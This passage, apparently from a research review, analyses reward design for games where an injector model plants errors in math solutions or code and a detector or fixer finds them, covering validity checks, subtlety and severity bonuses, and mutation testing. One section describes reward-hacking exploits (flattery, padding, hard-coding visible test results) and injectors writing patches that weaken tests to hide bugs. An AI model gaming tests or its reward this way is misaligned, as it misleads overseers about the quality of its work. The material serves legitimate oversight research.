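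The check has no comparable protection against rejecting real errors. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a model may notice a wrong step while continuing and correct it, which makes the step look right. Suppose the check uses four completions and accepts an error as real only if all four fail. If the solver recovers from a real error 20% of the time, the error passes with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the solver recovers half the time, the error passes only 6% of the time. A harmless edit that leaves the success rate at 75% passes 0.4% of the time. The check therefore lets through few harmless edits but discards many real errors, and it will discard more as solvers get better at correcting themselves.

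Like GASP's reward, the check can also count a true but distracting sentence as an error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions. Swapping the solver can therefore change whether the same edit counts as an error.

Repeated completion also takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* reports using about 23,000 GPU hours to generate eight completions for each of nearly a million steps. An injector that keeps learning needs new labels for every batch of edits.

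### Checking an edit against a reference step

Juneja and colleagues use a program instead of a language model to compare the edited step directly with the reference step. This avoids completions, so the result doesn't depend on whether a solver would have recovered from the error. Filters first keep the edit close to the original. The program then converts both steps to algebra where it can and tests whether they are equivalent. It also evaluates both at a set of test values and looks for a difference above one millionth. In the die puzzle, the correct step gives 2/9, or about 0.222, and the plain average gives 0.25, so the numerical test detects the error.

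Other tests check for clashing units, variables that change their meaning, theorems whose preconditions do not hold, and illegal operations such as division by zero. How the tests combine is unclear. The published formula multiplies their results and requires a product of 1 before a step qualifies as incorrect. Taken literally, this means an edit must fail every test to count as an error. The plain average would then not count, since it involves no units and no division by zero. The real program presumably combines the tests more loosely, but exactly how it does so determines which errors can earn the injector a reward.

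Comparing values also has a blind spot, since a step can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning. The trained detector of Juneja and colleagues missed such a case. For positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with a sum of 3, a solver had to decide whether

*a*/(1 + *a*²) + *b*/(1 + *b*²) + *c*/(1 + *c*²) ≤ 3/2.

The flawed step applied Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function (one that curves downwards). The function *x*/(1 + *x*²) is concave only up to √3, and the variables can be larger than that. The conclusion is still true because each term is at most 1/2. A test that compares results with a correct reference would find no difference, and a solver continuing from this step would reach the right answer. If an injector had planted this error, either check could have recorded it as no error and given a reward of −1.

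Juneja and colleagues describe missed preconditions as a recurring failure and suspect that their injector was too small to produce such errors. A faulty check could also explain the failure. They list a precondition test but do not say how a program recognises which theorem a step uses and whether its conditions hold. Counting how often the injector attempted such errors, and how the check labelled them, would distinguish between the two explanations. The detector did flag a solver that cancelled *x* − 1 from a fraction and then set *x* = 1, but this is a division by zero, which a program can easily test for. One success and a few failures are consistent with the detector having learned what the check could recognise, but they are too few to establish it.

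Another of their examples shows that experts can mislabel errors as well. A solver applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√*n*⌋/√*n*, whose terms change sign in growing blocks rather than one by one. Juneja and colleagues rightly call this invalid but wrongly add that the series converges conditionally. It diverges because the terms in each block add up to at least 2 in absolute value, so the partial sums don't converge.

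### Checking an edit with tests

For code, the designers can check whether an error is real by running the program. Choi and colleagues count an edit as a bug if the program still runs and at least one test fails. Any other edit earns the injector a reward of −1.

Liang and colleagues add conditions in sequence. The clean program must run and pass the chosen tests (*E* = 1), the edit must apply and respect limits on what it may change (*V* = 1), and the chosen tests must then fail (*T* = 1). Their formula is a product,

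*Q* = *E* × *V* × *T*,

so one failed condition makes the whole edit invalid. The first condition matters because a test that failed before the edit shows nothing about it. The other designated tests must also keep passing, which excludes edits that break everything but also real bugs with wide effects.

The injector of Wei and colleagues has more freedom, so more of its work has to be checked. It receives a codebase without instructions and has to work out how to run the tests, write the script that runs them and write the program that reads the results. A mistake in any of these steps could make a harmless edit look like a bug. Seven checks therefore cover the script and the program as well as the edit. For example, the script must find enough passing tests in the original code, and the edit must make a minimum number of them fail. The injector also supplies a patch that weakens the tests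 to hide the bug, and one check confirms that this patch hides some failures.

One of the seven checks, "inverse mutation testing", stops the injector from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. It restores one changed file at a time while leaving the others broken. If no failing test passes again, the check treats that file as irrelevant and rejects the whole bug. It also rejects some real errors. If two files each break the same tests on their own, restoring either one repairs nothing, so the check treats both as irrelevant. The injector loses 1 point when a bug fails validation, the largest penalty in its reward.

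A failing test is good evidence of a bug, but passing tests are weak evidence that there is none. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites earlier research in which tests written after the code caught only 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests. Whoever writes a test after the code tends to record what the code does, including its mistakes. In the example where a contract requires five retries, the edited program would pass a test suite that never counts the retries, and the injector would be penalised for a real error. This risk is greatest in the games where a model writes the tests itself.

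### What a faulty check does to the game

If the check wrongly rejects some kind of real error, the injector learns to avoid that kind and the detector never trains on it. The harm is worse if rejected edits go to the detector labeled "correct", because it then loses reward for flagging a real error. Chen et al. and Choi et al. avoid this mislabeling by discarding rejected edits, but this also removes harmless edits that could have taught the detector to ignore the injector's style.

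If the check accepts harmless edits, some labels will be wrong, and the problem gets worse as the detector improves. Suppose the injector is rewarded when the check accepts an edit and the detector doesn't flag it. Half of the injector's edits contain a real error, the check accepts 60% of real errors and 5% of harmless edits, and the detector flags 5% of harmless edits. When the detector catches 20% of real errors, 9% of the rewarded edits are harmless. That share rises to 17% when the detector catches 60% and to 61% when it catches 95%, even though the check hasn't changed. A better detector leaves fewer real errors to be rewarded, but harmless edits are rewarded as often as before because they contain nothing to detect.

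The injector learns from both real errors and edits that the check wrongly accepts as errors, so it produces more of the latter over time. A check that works well on a fixed dataset may therefore be too weak for long training between the injector and detector, and its rate of false acceptances matters more as the detector improves. Requiring 0% success after the edit keeps that rate low, but it also rejects many real errors.

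### Labelling without a known answer

Many tasks have no reference solution or test suite. An injector may then find an output that a reward model scores highly, with no way to tell whether the output is bad or deserves its score. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement between reward models as a substitute. It searches for responses that one reward model scores above a decent ordinary answer but on which the models disagree strongly, and labels them as the worse answer. After two rounds of adding about 1,000 such pairs and retraining, the search no longer found successful attacks. The method assumes that strange responses are probably bad, and misses errors that both reward models score highly.

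Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) examine the internals of a single reward model in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their "Hacker" writes responses that score highly with a frozen reward model, for instance by flattering the user, padding the answer or hard-coding the results of visible tests. An "Auditor" learns to separate these exploits from good responses. The Hacker resembles an injector and the Auditor resembles a detector, although the Hacker doesn't edit correct work. The Hacker sometimes writes a good response, so labeling all its responses as exploits would teach the Auditor to flag good work.

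Their labelling rule needs two responses to the same request, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. It calculates

*S* = (1 − *C*) × *G*.

*G* is the Hacker's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. It is zero if the Hacker scores no higher than the preferred response. *C* compares directions in the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes its score. It is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred response does, and lower otherwise. Only responses with a high *S* become examples of exploits.

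Suppose the preferred response scores 0.8, the rejected one 0.4 and the Hacker's 1.0, so *G* = 0.5. If *C* = 0.9, the Hacker's response looks like a better version of the preferred one, and *S* is 0.05. If *C* = 0.1, it has gained its score in some other way, and *S* is 0.45.

Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on exploits chosen by different rules. The first column of numbers gives the probability that the Auditor ranks a good response above an exploit (0.5 is chance), averaged over three kinds of exploit. The second gives the share of coding answers that still gamed the tests after the Auditor guided another model's training.

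| Rule for choosing exploits | Correct ranking | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every Hacker response | 0.74 | 27.9% |
| Direction only (*C*) | 0.70 | 25.8% |
| Excess score only (*G*) | 0.78 | 21.7% |
| Task measure confirms the exploit | 0.80 | 19.8% |
| Both factors (*S*) | 0.82 | 18.4% |

Filtering clearly helps, and most of the gain comes from the excess score. The rule does as well as labels confirmed by a task measure, so it can be used where there is no way to check the Hacker's responses. The Auditor's ranking score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 when Beigi and colleagues chose test cases in which good responses had a low *C* and exploits a high one, so it hadn't merely learned to measure *C*. But the method needs human preferences, and Beigi and colleagues checked the good examples against task measures. They also acknowledge as a limitation that an exploit resembling what people preferred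 gets a low *S* and drops out of the training set.

The rule determines only what the Auditor learns from. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a term that falls sharply as the Auditor rates the response as more suspicious. The response doesn't have to be bad to earn a high reward, so this design produces exploits only while they are the easiest way to a high score. When Beigi and colleagues instead multiplied the score by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the response was good, the yield of confirmed exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because an honest, good response also earns a high reward under that formula.

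## Should subtle or severe errors earn more?

Once a validity check has excluded harmless edits, designers can reward some real errors more than others. They could give a bonus for subtlety (how hard an error is to detect or repair) or for severity (how much it damages the final result), and the two bonuses can favour different errors.

### How subtlety and severity conflict

The table uses invented numbers to compare three errors in a calculation. A rounding slip barely changes the result, and the detector usually misses it. A sign error ruins the result, and the detector flags it half the time. A missing step destroys the result, and the detector nearly always flags it.

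| Error | Chance of detection | Severity | Evasion alone | Evasion × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding slip | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Sign error | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Missing step | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the reward depends only on evasion, the injector earns the most by planting rounding slips. If the reward is evasion multiplied by severity, the sign error earns ten times as much as the rounding slip. The missing step also earns slightly more than the rounding slip, although the detector has little left to learn from the missing step.

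The conflict matters most if harmful errors are generally easier to find, and results from code review suggest they are. In *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of review agents, every agent found a larger share of high-severity defects than of others, and low-severity defects had the lowest detection rate. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also found that detection fell with severity for most models, most sharply for trivial defects. It suggests that minor defects often depend on finer details of meaning or local convention. But a reviewer also chooses what to report, so a model may notice some minor defects and leave them out.

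Severe errors can also be subtle. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 defects that had passed review in open-source projects. The median defect lasted 88 days before a later change fixed it. A language model rated 124 of the defects as major, 83 as minor and 5 as critical, and in 129 cases the code gave a wrong result without raising an error. Part of the overlap between severity and subtlety comes from the rating scheme, which defines a major defect as one that silently misbehaves for most users. Critical defects cause crashes, data corruption or security failures on common paths, and they may be rare here because reviewers and tests catch them early.

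The amount of damage a bug does is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to repair. Choi and colleagues measured what share of the tests each bug broke, and how often models repaired bugs from different sources when they could see the test output. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the bugs | Tests broken | Repaired by a 7B model | Repaired by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 66.2 | 58.3 | 67.7 |
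| A model's faulty draft, edited by people | 54.2 | 30.8 | 53.5 |
| The 7B model's own mistakes | 64.5 | 7.1 | 44.9 |
| A 20B model's own mistakes | 53.5 | 7.0 | 50.4 |

The bugs that people planted and the 7B model's own mistakes broke almost the same share of tests, yet the 7B model repaired 58% of the planted bugs and 7% of its own mistakes. The 7B model naturally struggles with mistakes it made itself, but GPT-5.2, which didn't make them, also did worse on them than on the planted bugs, though by a smaller margin. The share of broken tests is a crude measure of severity, since a serious bug such as a missing permission check may break only one test.

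### A bonus for errors that resist diagnosis

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* combines a reward for being wrong with a bonus for subtlety. In its Hide and Seek Game (HSG), the injector receives a mathematics question, without a correct solution to edit, and writes a wrong answer. The detector writes a diagnosis, which a separate frozen model uses to correct the answer. The injector and the detector are the same model with different instructions.

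Every reward in the game uses one formula, which combines a main reward with a secondary one:

*R*(main, secondary) = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary).

The designers apply it several times, one inside another. For answers and diagnoses with good format and length, the steps are:

1. A wrong answer gives the injector a base reward of 1, and a right answer gives it 0.05.
2. The detector's main reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0.05 for an incorrect one. Its secondary reward is 1 if the third model then corrects the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The detector therefore earns 1, 0.6, 0.05 or 0.03.
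3. The injector's bonus comes from the same formula. The main reward is now 1 minus the detector's reward, and the secondary reward is 1 if the correction fails.
4. The formula combines the base reward from step 1 with this bonus.

If the detector misses an error and the correction fails, the detector earns 0.03. The bonus is therefore 0.97 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.97, and the injector earns 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.97) = 0.988. Rewards for the other outcomes are calculated the same way.

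| Outcome | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| No error | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Error caught and corrected | 0.61 |
| Error caught but not corrected | 0.76 |
| Error missed but corrected | 0.83 |
| Error missed and not corrected | 0.99 |

Most of the reward is for being wrong. Any error raises it from at most 0.05 to at least 0.61, while hiding the error completely adds only another 0.38. If the scale runs from 0 for no error to 1 for a missed error, a caught and corrected error earns about 0.61, compared with 0.5 in the game of Juneja and colleagues. At that level, the ambitious attempt at the die puzzle beats the blatant error only if it produces a real error more than 68% of the time. (This assumes that the third model corrects every caught error and no missed one.)

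HSG scores each answer against the average of a group of eight, so the reward for being wrong loses its influence as the injector improves. Training therefore shifts from producing errors to hiding them, even though the formula stays the same. Suppose one answer is right, and the detector catches five errors, which are then corrected, and misses two, which stay uncorrected. The advantages are about −2.17 for the right answer, −0.08 for the caught errors and +1.28 for the missed ones, so the strongest signal is to avoid right answers. If all eight answers are wrong, with six caught and two missed, they all receive the reward for being wrong, so it cancels. The advantages are then −0.58 for the caught errors and +1.73 for the missed ones, the same as if caught errors earned 0 and missed ones 1.

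Multiplying the two parts also prevents an injector from earning the bonus without making an error. If the designers added 0.6 for a real error and 0.4 for evasion, the harmless rewording in the die puzzle would earn 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 despite containing no error.

HSG favours subtle errors again when it chooses the detector's training data, because the detector trains only on the highest-earning of the eight answers. If each error had a 20% chance of escaping the detector, about 83% of groups would contain at least one missed error. But this selection also magnifies labelling mistakes. If the answer checker rejects a correct answer because of unusual notation, the detector will probably call it correct. That counts as a missed error, which is likely to earn the highest reward in the group.

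HSG's main weakness as training for oversight is that the detector sees the reference answer. The detector can usually recognize a wrong answer by comparing it with the reference, so missed errors should be rare and the bonus depends mostly on whether the correction succeeds. A changed digit in the last line is obvious next to the reference answer but may be hard to find without it, and an overseer usually has no reference answer. The bonus seems to change which errors the injector makes, since its answers resisted correction in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for an injector trained without the detector's feedback. However, resistance to correction is close to what the bonus rewards.

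### Rewarding bugs that are hard to repair

Games about code usually measure a bug's subtlety by how often a fixer fails to repair it. In Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), by Wei and colleagues, one 32-billion-parameter model both injects and repairs bugs, and both roles update the same weights. The model injects bugs by removing code from a real project or reversing old changes, then typically makes eight attempts to repair each one. Each attempt earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Failed repairs become new bugs to fix, so the model also practises on its own unintentional mistakes.

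Let *s* be the solve rate, the share of attempts that repair the bug. The injector earns

- −1 if the bug fails the validity check,
- −0.8 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

The reward rises as *s* approaches 0, which seems to encourage bugs that the fixer almost never repairs. But the fixer gets only eight attempts, so a bug that it could repair once in a hundred tries will usually look impossible to repair.

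Let *p* be the true probability that one attempt succeeds. The average of 1 − 1.8*s* is 1 − 1.8*p*. When all eight attempts fail, this formula would give 1, but the injector actually receives −0.8, which is 1.8 less. Eight failures in a row have a probability of (1 − *p*)⁸, so the average reward for a valid bug is

*R*(*p*) = 1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸.

| True chance of repair, *p* | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Average reward |
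|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | −0.68 |
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 2% | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | about 0% | −0.44 |

The average is highest where its slope is zero, at (1 − *p*)⁷ = 1/8, or *p* ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues give the best target as around 0.2. The size of the penalty does not affect the target, but the number of attempts does. The best target would be 0.37 with four attempts and 0.17 with sixteen, so encouraging harder bugs takes more computation.

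Choi and colleagues reward moderate difficulty instead. A valid bug earns 1 if the fixer repairs it in 25% to 75% of attempts, and −0.2 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. They use four attempts, so any bug with both a success and a failure earns 1. Only these bugs give the fixer a group-relative signal, so the injector is in effect rewarded for providing one. Its expected reward is highest when the fixer repairs a bug half the time. A bug that the fixer repairs 80% of the time earns 0.51 on average under this reward but −0.44 in SSR.

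### Does rewarding difficulty help?

Wei and colleagues tested whether the solve rate mattered by training another version of SSR in which a bug earned 1 for passing the validity check and −1 for failing it. On 1,231 real software tasks, the version with solve-rate feedback had only a slight advantage, which they call "largely negligible".

Wei and colleagues attribute this to the solve rate being a noisy single number, from which the injector can hardly learn what made a bug hard. The formula for *R*(*p*) supports this explanation. Bugs with repair probabilities of 0.17 and 0.37 both earn 0.29 on average, only 0.08 below the maximum. The reward for a single bug at the best target has a standard deviation of 0.44, so luck in the eight attempts easily hides such differences. Wei and colleagues add that bugs of the wrong difficulty make the fixer's training less efficient but do not harm it.

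The solve-rate reward may have had a benefit that the experiment could not detect. Training lasted only 150 steps, and the benchmark scores have a standard error of about 2%. The scores also measure the fixer, so the reward may have produced harder bugs without producing a noticeably better fixer. In both versions, the injector shared its weights with the fixer and changed as the fixer learned, even when the injector's reward ignored difficulty. A separate injector would not benefit from the fixer's training in this way. The instructions also required substantial bugs, with minimum numbers of changed files and failing tests, which left less for the reward to improve.

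Experiments with a related game support the same conclusion. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), from which Wei and colleagues adapted their reward, one model both sets and solves coding problems. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced its reward for setting problems with one that peaks when half the attempts succeed, and final accuracy fell by 2%. This compares two ways of rewarding difficulty, so it doesn't show what happens without any such reward. *Absolute Zero* also reports a version in which the model never trains as a problem-setter, which scored 1.4 points lower. Neither experiment involves planted errors, and Chae and colleagues used models with only 3 and 7 billion parameters.

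Training the injector also added little in Choi and colleagues' game. The average repair rate was 29.1% with a trained injector and 27.9% with a frozen one. If anything, this comparison understates the benefit of training, because the fixer paired with the frozen injector also practised on bugs from people and other models.

The result was very different in GASP, the game in which a solver continues a damaged solution. Training the injector more than doubled the smallest model's recovery rate. However, GASP has no separate reward for validity, so the injector had to learn from the solver's failures both to make errors and to make them effective. In SSR, the validity check already rewards the injector for making real errors, and the solve-rate reward can only improve on that.

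### Why a repair rate is a poor guide for a detector

A detector game could replace the solve rate with a catch rate, the share of several readings in which the detector flags the error. But the penalty for impossible bugs would then no longer work as intended. A bug that nobody can repair has a solve rate of exactly 0 and earns −0.8, whereas the detector would still flag an undetectable error at its false-alarm rate *f*. Under SSR's formula, such an error would earn on average −0.28 at *f* = 0.05, 0.24 at *f* = 0.15, and close to the maximum at *f* = 0.26. Choi and colleagues' reward would favor undetectable errors even more if the detector guessed, because it would then flag them half the time.

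Designers could reduce this problem by having the detector also read the original version several times, and rewarding an error only if the detector flags the version containing it more often than the original. That would double the number of readings and add noise to the comparison, but undetectable errors would no longer have an advantage.

Keeping the repair rate avoids this difficulty but undervalues errors that are hard to find and easy to fix. Most of the defects that Patel and colleagues collected are of this kind. All of them had passed review, yet the rating model estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs would take less than 15 minutes. When Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the original programming tasks, the models completed 60.7% of them on average, but they both completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8% of cases. When the instructions described the defect,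 the average success rate was 91.2%.

SSR's fixer is closer to the second situation, because the tests it receives specify what the code should do. A bug that the fixer repaired 91% of the time would earn about −0.64. This penalty makes sense for training a fixer, which has little to learn from such a bug. For a detector, the same reward would discourage some of the errors it most needs to practice on. The evidence is indirect, since Patel and colleagues' models were writing code rather than reviewing it.

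### Weighting errors by damage

Chen and colleagues make something close to severity a condition for reward, since they count an edit as an error only if the solver never succeeds after it. All errors that meet this threshold and evade the detector earn the same reward, however much damage they do. SSR's minimum number of failing tests is the same type of threshold.

The drop in success is an imperfect measure of severity because the check does not distinguish an answer that is slightly off from one that makes no sense. A severe sign error fails the check if the solver corrects it even once, while a rounding error passes if it changes the last digit and the answer has to match exactly.

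A graded version could multiply evasion by the drop in success rate, so an error that lowers the rate from 90% to 30% would have a severity of 0.6. No published experiment appears to compare rewarding an injector in proportion to damage with rewarding it for evasion alone. The case for severity weighting therefore rests on theory and on experience in other fields.

The theory comes from models of auditing. In *Audit Games* (2013), a defender chooses which target to inspect and an attacker chooses which one to attack. The attacker's gain depends on the target and on whether the defender inspects it, and an attacker who is caught also pays a fine. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies a similar model to alerts about database misuse. In its example, a violator who escapes the audit gains an amount equal to the total severity of the alerts triggered by the violation. The game is zero-sum,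 so the auditor loses more by missing a serious violation than by missing a minor one.

For an injector, the corresponding reward is *w*(1 − *d*), where *w* is the error's severity and *d* the chance of detection. Suppose the detector keeps catching 10% of rounding slips, which then earn 0.045. Sign errors earn 0.9(1 − *d*), so the injector will plant them until the detector catches 95% of them. With a reward for evasion alone, the injector starts with rounding slips, and sign errors don't earn more until the detector catches over half of those slips. Severity weighting therefore makes the detector learn the more damaging errors first.

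Even mild weighting for severity can change which error earns the injector more. If the designers raise severity to the power 0.2 before multiplying, both errors earn about 0.49, and with any higher power the sign error earns more. A low power would still leave some reward for minor errors, so the detector would be more likely to keep getting examples of them.

The audit models assume the severity of each violation is known, but in training someone has to measure it, and the injector's intention is not a reliable guide. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports, all meant to be clinically significant. Four radiologists read the reports without knowing which errors had been planted, and judged 71% of the hallucinations (unsupported findings added to a report) to be insignificant. The share was 83% in reports with the fewest planted errors and 65% in those with the most.

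*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes similar failures. One report supposedly contained a significant omission but was identical to the original. In another, the planted "error" changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". An injector whose reward depended on its own severity labels could earn more by labeling every error severe, so the severity rating has to come from a source other than the injector.

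Independent severity ratings could come from machine translation. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) uses an automatic metric that marks translation errors as minor, major or critical, and converts the marks into rewards for individual words or parts of words. The severity weights follow an established quality framework but need adjusting for each task. This method trains a translator to avoid errors. If the weights were reversed to train an injector, it would learn to write whatever the metric marks as critical, including harmless text marked critical by mistake.

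For code, designers could instead weight each test before training, so that breaking a payment test earns more than breaking a formatting test. The injector could not influence those weights, provided it cannot change or choose the tests. The weights would still reflect only part of the damage, since a failing test does not show how many users would encounter the bug or whether they could work around it.

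## How are trivial edits discouraged?

A trivial edit either leaves the work correct, as a rewording does, or plants an error so shallow that the detector learns nothing from finding it, such as counting three odd faces on the die instead of two. A validity check should reject the rewording, but it accepts the miscount, which is a real error. To discourage shallow errors, designers need a further rule, such as a limit on the edit's size or an instruction to the injector.

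### Edits that change nothing

Software testers dealt with harmless edits long before language models existed. Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if the test's result differs from its result on the original program. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) describes equivalent mutants, which differ from the original in their text but always produce the same output, so no test can kill them. BugLab produced an equivalent mutant when it rewrote `x.find(y) == -1` as `x.find(y) <= -1`.

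No procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. Suppose an edit changes only the line that prints a result, and that line runs after a call to some function. The edit changes the output unless the function runs forever. Deciding whether the edit matters therefore means deciding whether the function finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

If every test still passes after an edit, the mutant may be equivalent, or it may be what *Cerebro* (2021) calls "stubborn", meaning that some test could kill it but it is very hard to kill. People can't always tell which it is either, since early research cited in *Cerebro* found that they misjudge about 20% of mutants. The game of Wei and colleagues gives −1 for any mutant that the tests don't kill, whether equivalent or stubborn.

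Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to plant privacy bugs in the code of products such as WhatsApp and Messenger. Of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, 25% were identical to the original code. In a manual check of 381 mutants, 36% were equivalent, and in more than 60% of those the model had only added a comment. In one case, the model added a comment saying that the code now skipped a check on inactive users, but did not change the code. The 25% and 36% figures overstate how often the model fails to plant a bug, because they leave out the bugs that existing tests caught.

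Simple filters remove most of these edits. Meta's engineers compared the text of the two versions after deleting comments, then had a language model judge the remaining mutants. Together, these steps reached a precision of 0.95 (the share of rejected mutants that really were equivalent) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of equivalent mutants that were rejected). The judge alone had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. They attribute the high combined scores to easy cases, because the model that wrote the mutants usually either changed the program's behaviour obviously or changed nothing. The cases could become harder if an injector were trained against the filter, because any harmless edit that passed could be rewarded.

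Comparing compiled code is a safer check. If a compiler turns both versions into the same machine code, they behave identically, so this check never rejects a real bug. However, it finds only about 30% of equivalent mutants, according to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017). When Shu and colleagues tested language models on Java code, the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average 75% higher than that of compiler-based methods. But a language model can mistake a real bug for a harmless edit, which makes it a riskier basis for a penalty.

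### Keeping a mathematical edit close to the original

A step in a mathematical solution has no test suite, so Juneja and colleagues compare the edited step with the reference step. They check that the edited step is neither a near copy nor a different step altogether.

| Property of the edited step | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Length | half to double the reference |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.5 to 0.9 |
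| Edit distance | at most 0.35 |
| Overlap in names, numbers and operators | 0.5 to 0.95 |

A small language model turns each step into a list of numbers, and the similarity score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one step into the other, usually divided by the longer step's length. Under the edit limit, an injector can change up to 70 characters in a 200-character step. Juneja and colleagues chose the limits by validation and report that similar values worked about as well.

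These limits don't exclude shallow errors. Early in training, the injector planted a miscount of the odd faces of a die, an edit that changed less than 10% of the characters in the step. The limits therefore can't explain why the injector later moved on to subtler errors, but the reward for evading the detector might.

The later error, the plain average, is hard to reconcile with the limit on edit distance. It is about 380 characters long and the correct step printed with it is about 210, so the edit must have added at least 170 characters, or about 44% of the longer text. Either the injector was editing a later step of the solution, or the program did not enforce the limit strictly.

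The upper limits on similarity and overlap also make it harder to plant very small errors. The overlap is the number of names, numbers and operators that the two steps share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a step has *n* of these and the injector replaces one number, the overlap is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which exceeds 0.95 once *n* reaches 40. Changing "increasing" to "decreasing" leaves the overlap at 1, so a strict program would reject this edit too. The similarity limit probably has the same effect, since replacing one digit in a long step hardly changes its wording.

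An injector could get around the similarity limit by rewording the rest of the step, which lowers the similarity score without changing the error. The detector might then learn to treat unusual wording as a sign of an error.

### Making a bug in code large enough

Wei and colleagues instead require each bug to change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of tests fail. The file-reversion check (inverse mutation testing) stops the injector from meeting the file minimum with pointless changes to extra files. But the check restores whole files, so an injector can still surround one broken line with harmless changes in the same file.

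Mathematics and code need different limits on edit size because they differ in scale and in how designers check them. A solution step is often only a few sentences long. If the injector rewrites most of it, the result may be a different step, and comparing it with the reference no longer shows whether it is wrong. A test suite can check a program however much of it has changed, so the validity check doesn't require a maximum edit size. A bigger risk in code is a bug too small to teach the fixer much, since the tests the fixer receives can lead it straight to a single wrong line.

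Traditional mutation testing uses small code edits, and Jia and Harman give two reasons. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so a few small changes should be enough to imitate their mistakes. The second is the "coupling effect", the hypothesis that tests which catch all simple faults also catch most complex ones. In one set of experiments, tests designed to catch programs with a single planted change also caught over 99% of programs with two or three.

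The coupling effect concerns catching faults, not repairing them. A fixer that can correct a wrong constant may still be unable to rebuild a missing function. A detector's task is more like a test's, so small edits may be better practice for a detector than for a fixer. This is only an analogy, because the experiments used test suites, not models that read code.

### Changing the instructions

Minimum sizes did not prevent shallow bugs. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of instructing the injector while keeping the reward the same:

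- **Plain:** introduce bugs, with no guidance on what kind.
- **Removal:** delete substantial pieces of code but keep the project runnable.
- **Removal and history:** either delete code or undo selected past changes, such as bug fixes, and adjust the remaining code so that it still runs. The choice between the two is random.

Wei and colleagues then measured how well the trained models solved 1,231 real software tasks. Plain instructions gave the worst results, removal did better, and removal with history did best. The researchers call the differences subtle but meaningful. They put the standard error at about 2% on the 500 tasks from one of their two benchmarks, so chance may have affected the order.

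With plain instructions, the injector tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, even though those instructions included the same minimums for changed files and failing tests as the history instructions. An injector can meet the file minimum by changing one line in each file, and a single wrong constant in a widely used function can make many tests fail.

The reward penalises bugs that the fixer repairs most of the time, so it should have discouraged one-line changes if they were as easy to repair as they look, but they persisted. Changing the instructions had a clearer effect on the fixer than including the solve rate in the reward did.

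One likely reason is that an instruction affects the injector's first attempt, whereas a reward can only reinforce what the injector already does occasionally. If it almost never deletes a whole function, it will rarely be rewarded for doing so. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the injector close to the strategy in its instructions while training it to pass the validity checks and adjust the difficulty.

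The best instructions for a fixer may not be best for a detector, since missing code is hard to rebuild but often easy to notice. Undoing past bug fixes looks more promising for a detector because it restores code that people once accepted as finished.

### Grading the penalties

*SWE-growth* (Liang and colleagues, November 2026) penalizes edits differently depending on how they fail. It uses 101 resolved software issues from 92 repositories. For each issue, the designers restore the repaired code, an injector model plants a new bug, and a fixer model makes four attempts to repair it. A third model, the teacher, then attempts the bugs that the fixer did not repair in all four attempts. The injector and fixer start from the same 30-billion-parameter model but train separately, while the teacher stays frozen. Before this process begins, the injector trains on examples made by reversing successful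 repairs.

The injector earns

- −1 if the program no longer runs or the edit is catastrophic,
- −0.4 if the program can still run but the patch is invalid for another reason,
- 0 if the edit is otherwise sound but no target test fails,
- 1 for a valid bug that is useful for training the fixer, and 0 for any other valid bug.

This grading lets the injector learn even when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts earn −1, −1, −0.4 and 0. Under a flat penalty, all four would earn the same reward, so the injector would learn nothing from them. Under the graded penalties, their advantages are about −0.94, −0.94, +0.47 and +1.41. The injector learns to keep the program running and to stay within the limits on edits. But the highest advantage goes to the edit that made no target test fail, which may be a harmless rewording.

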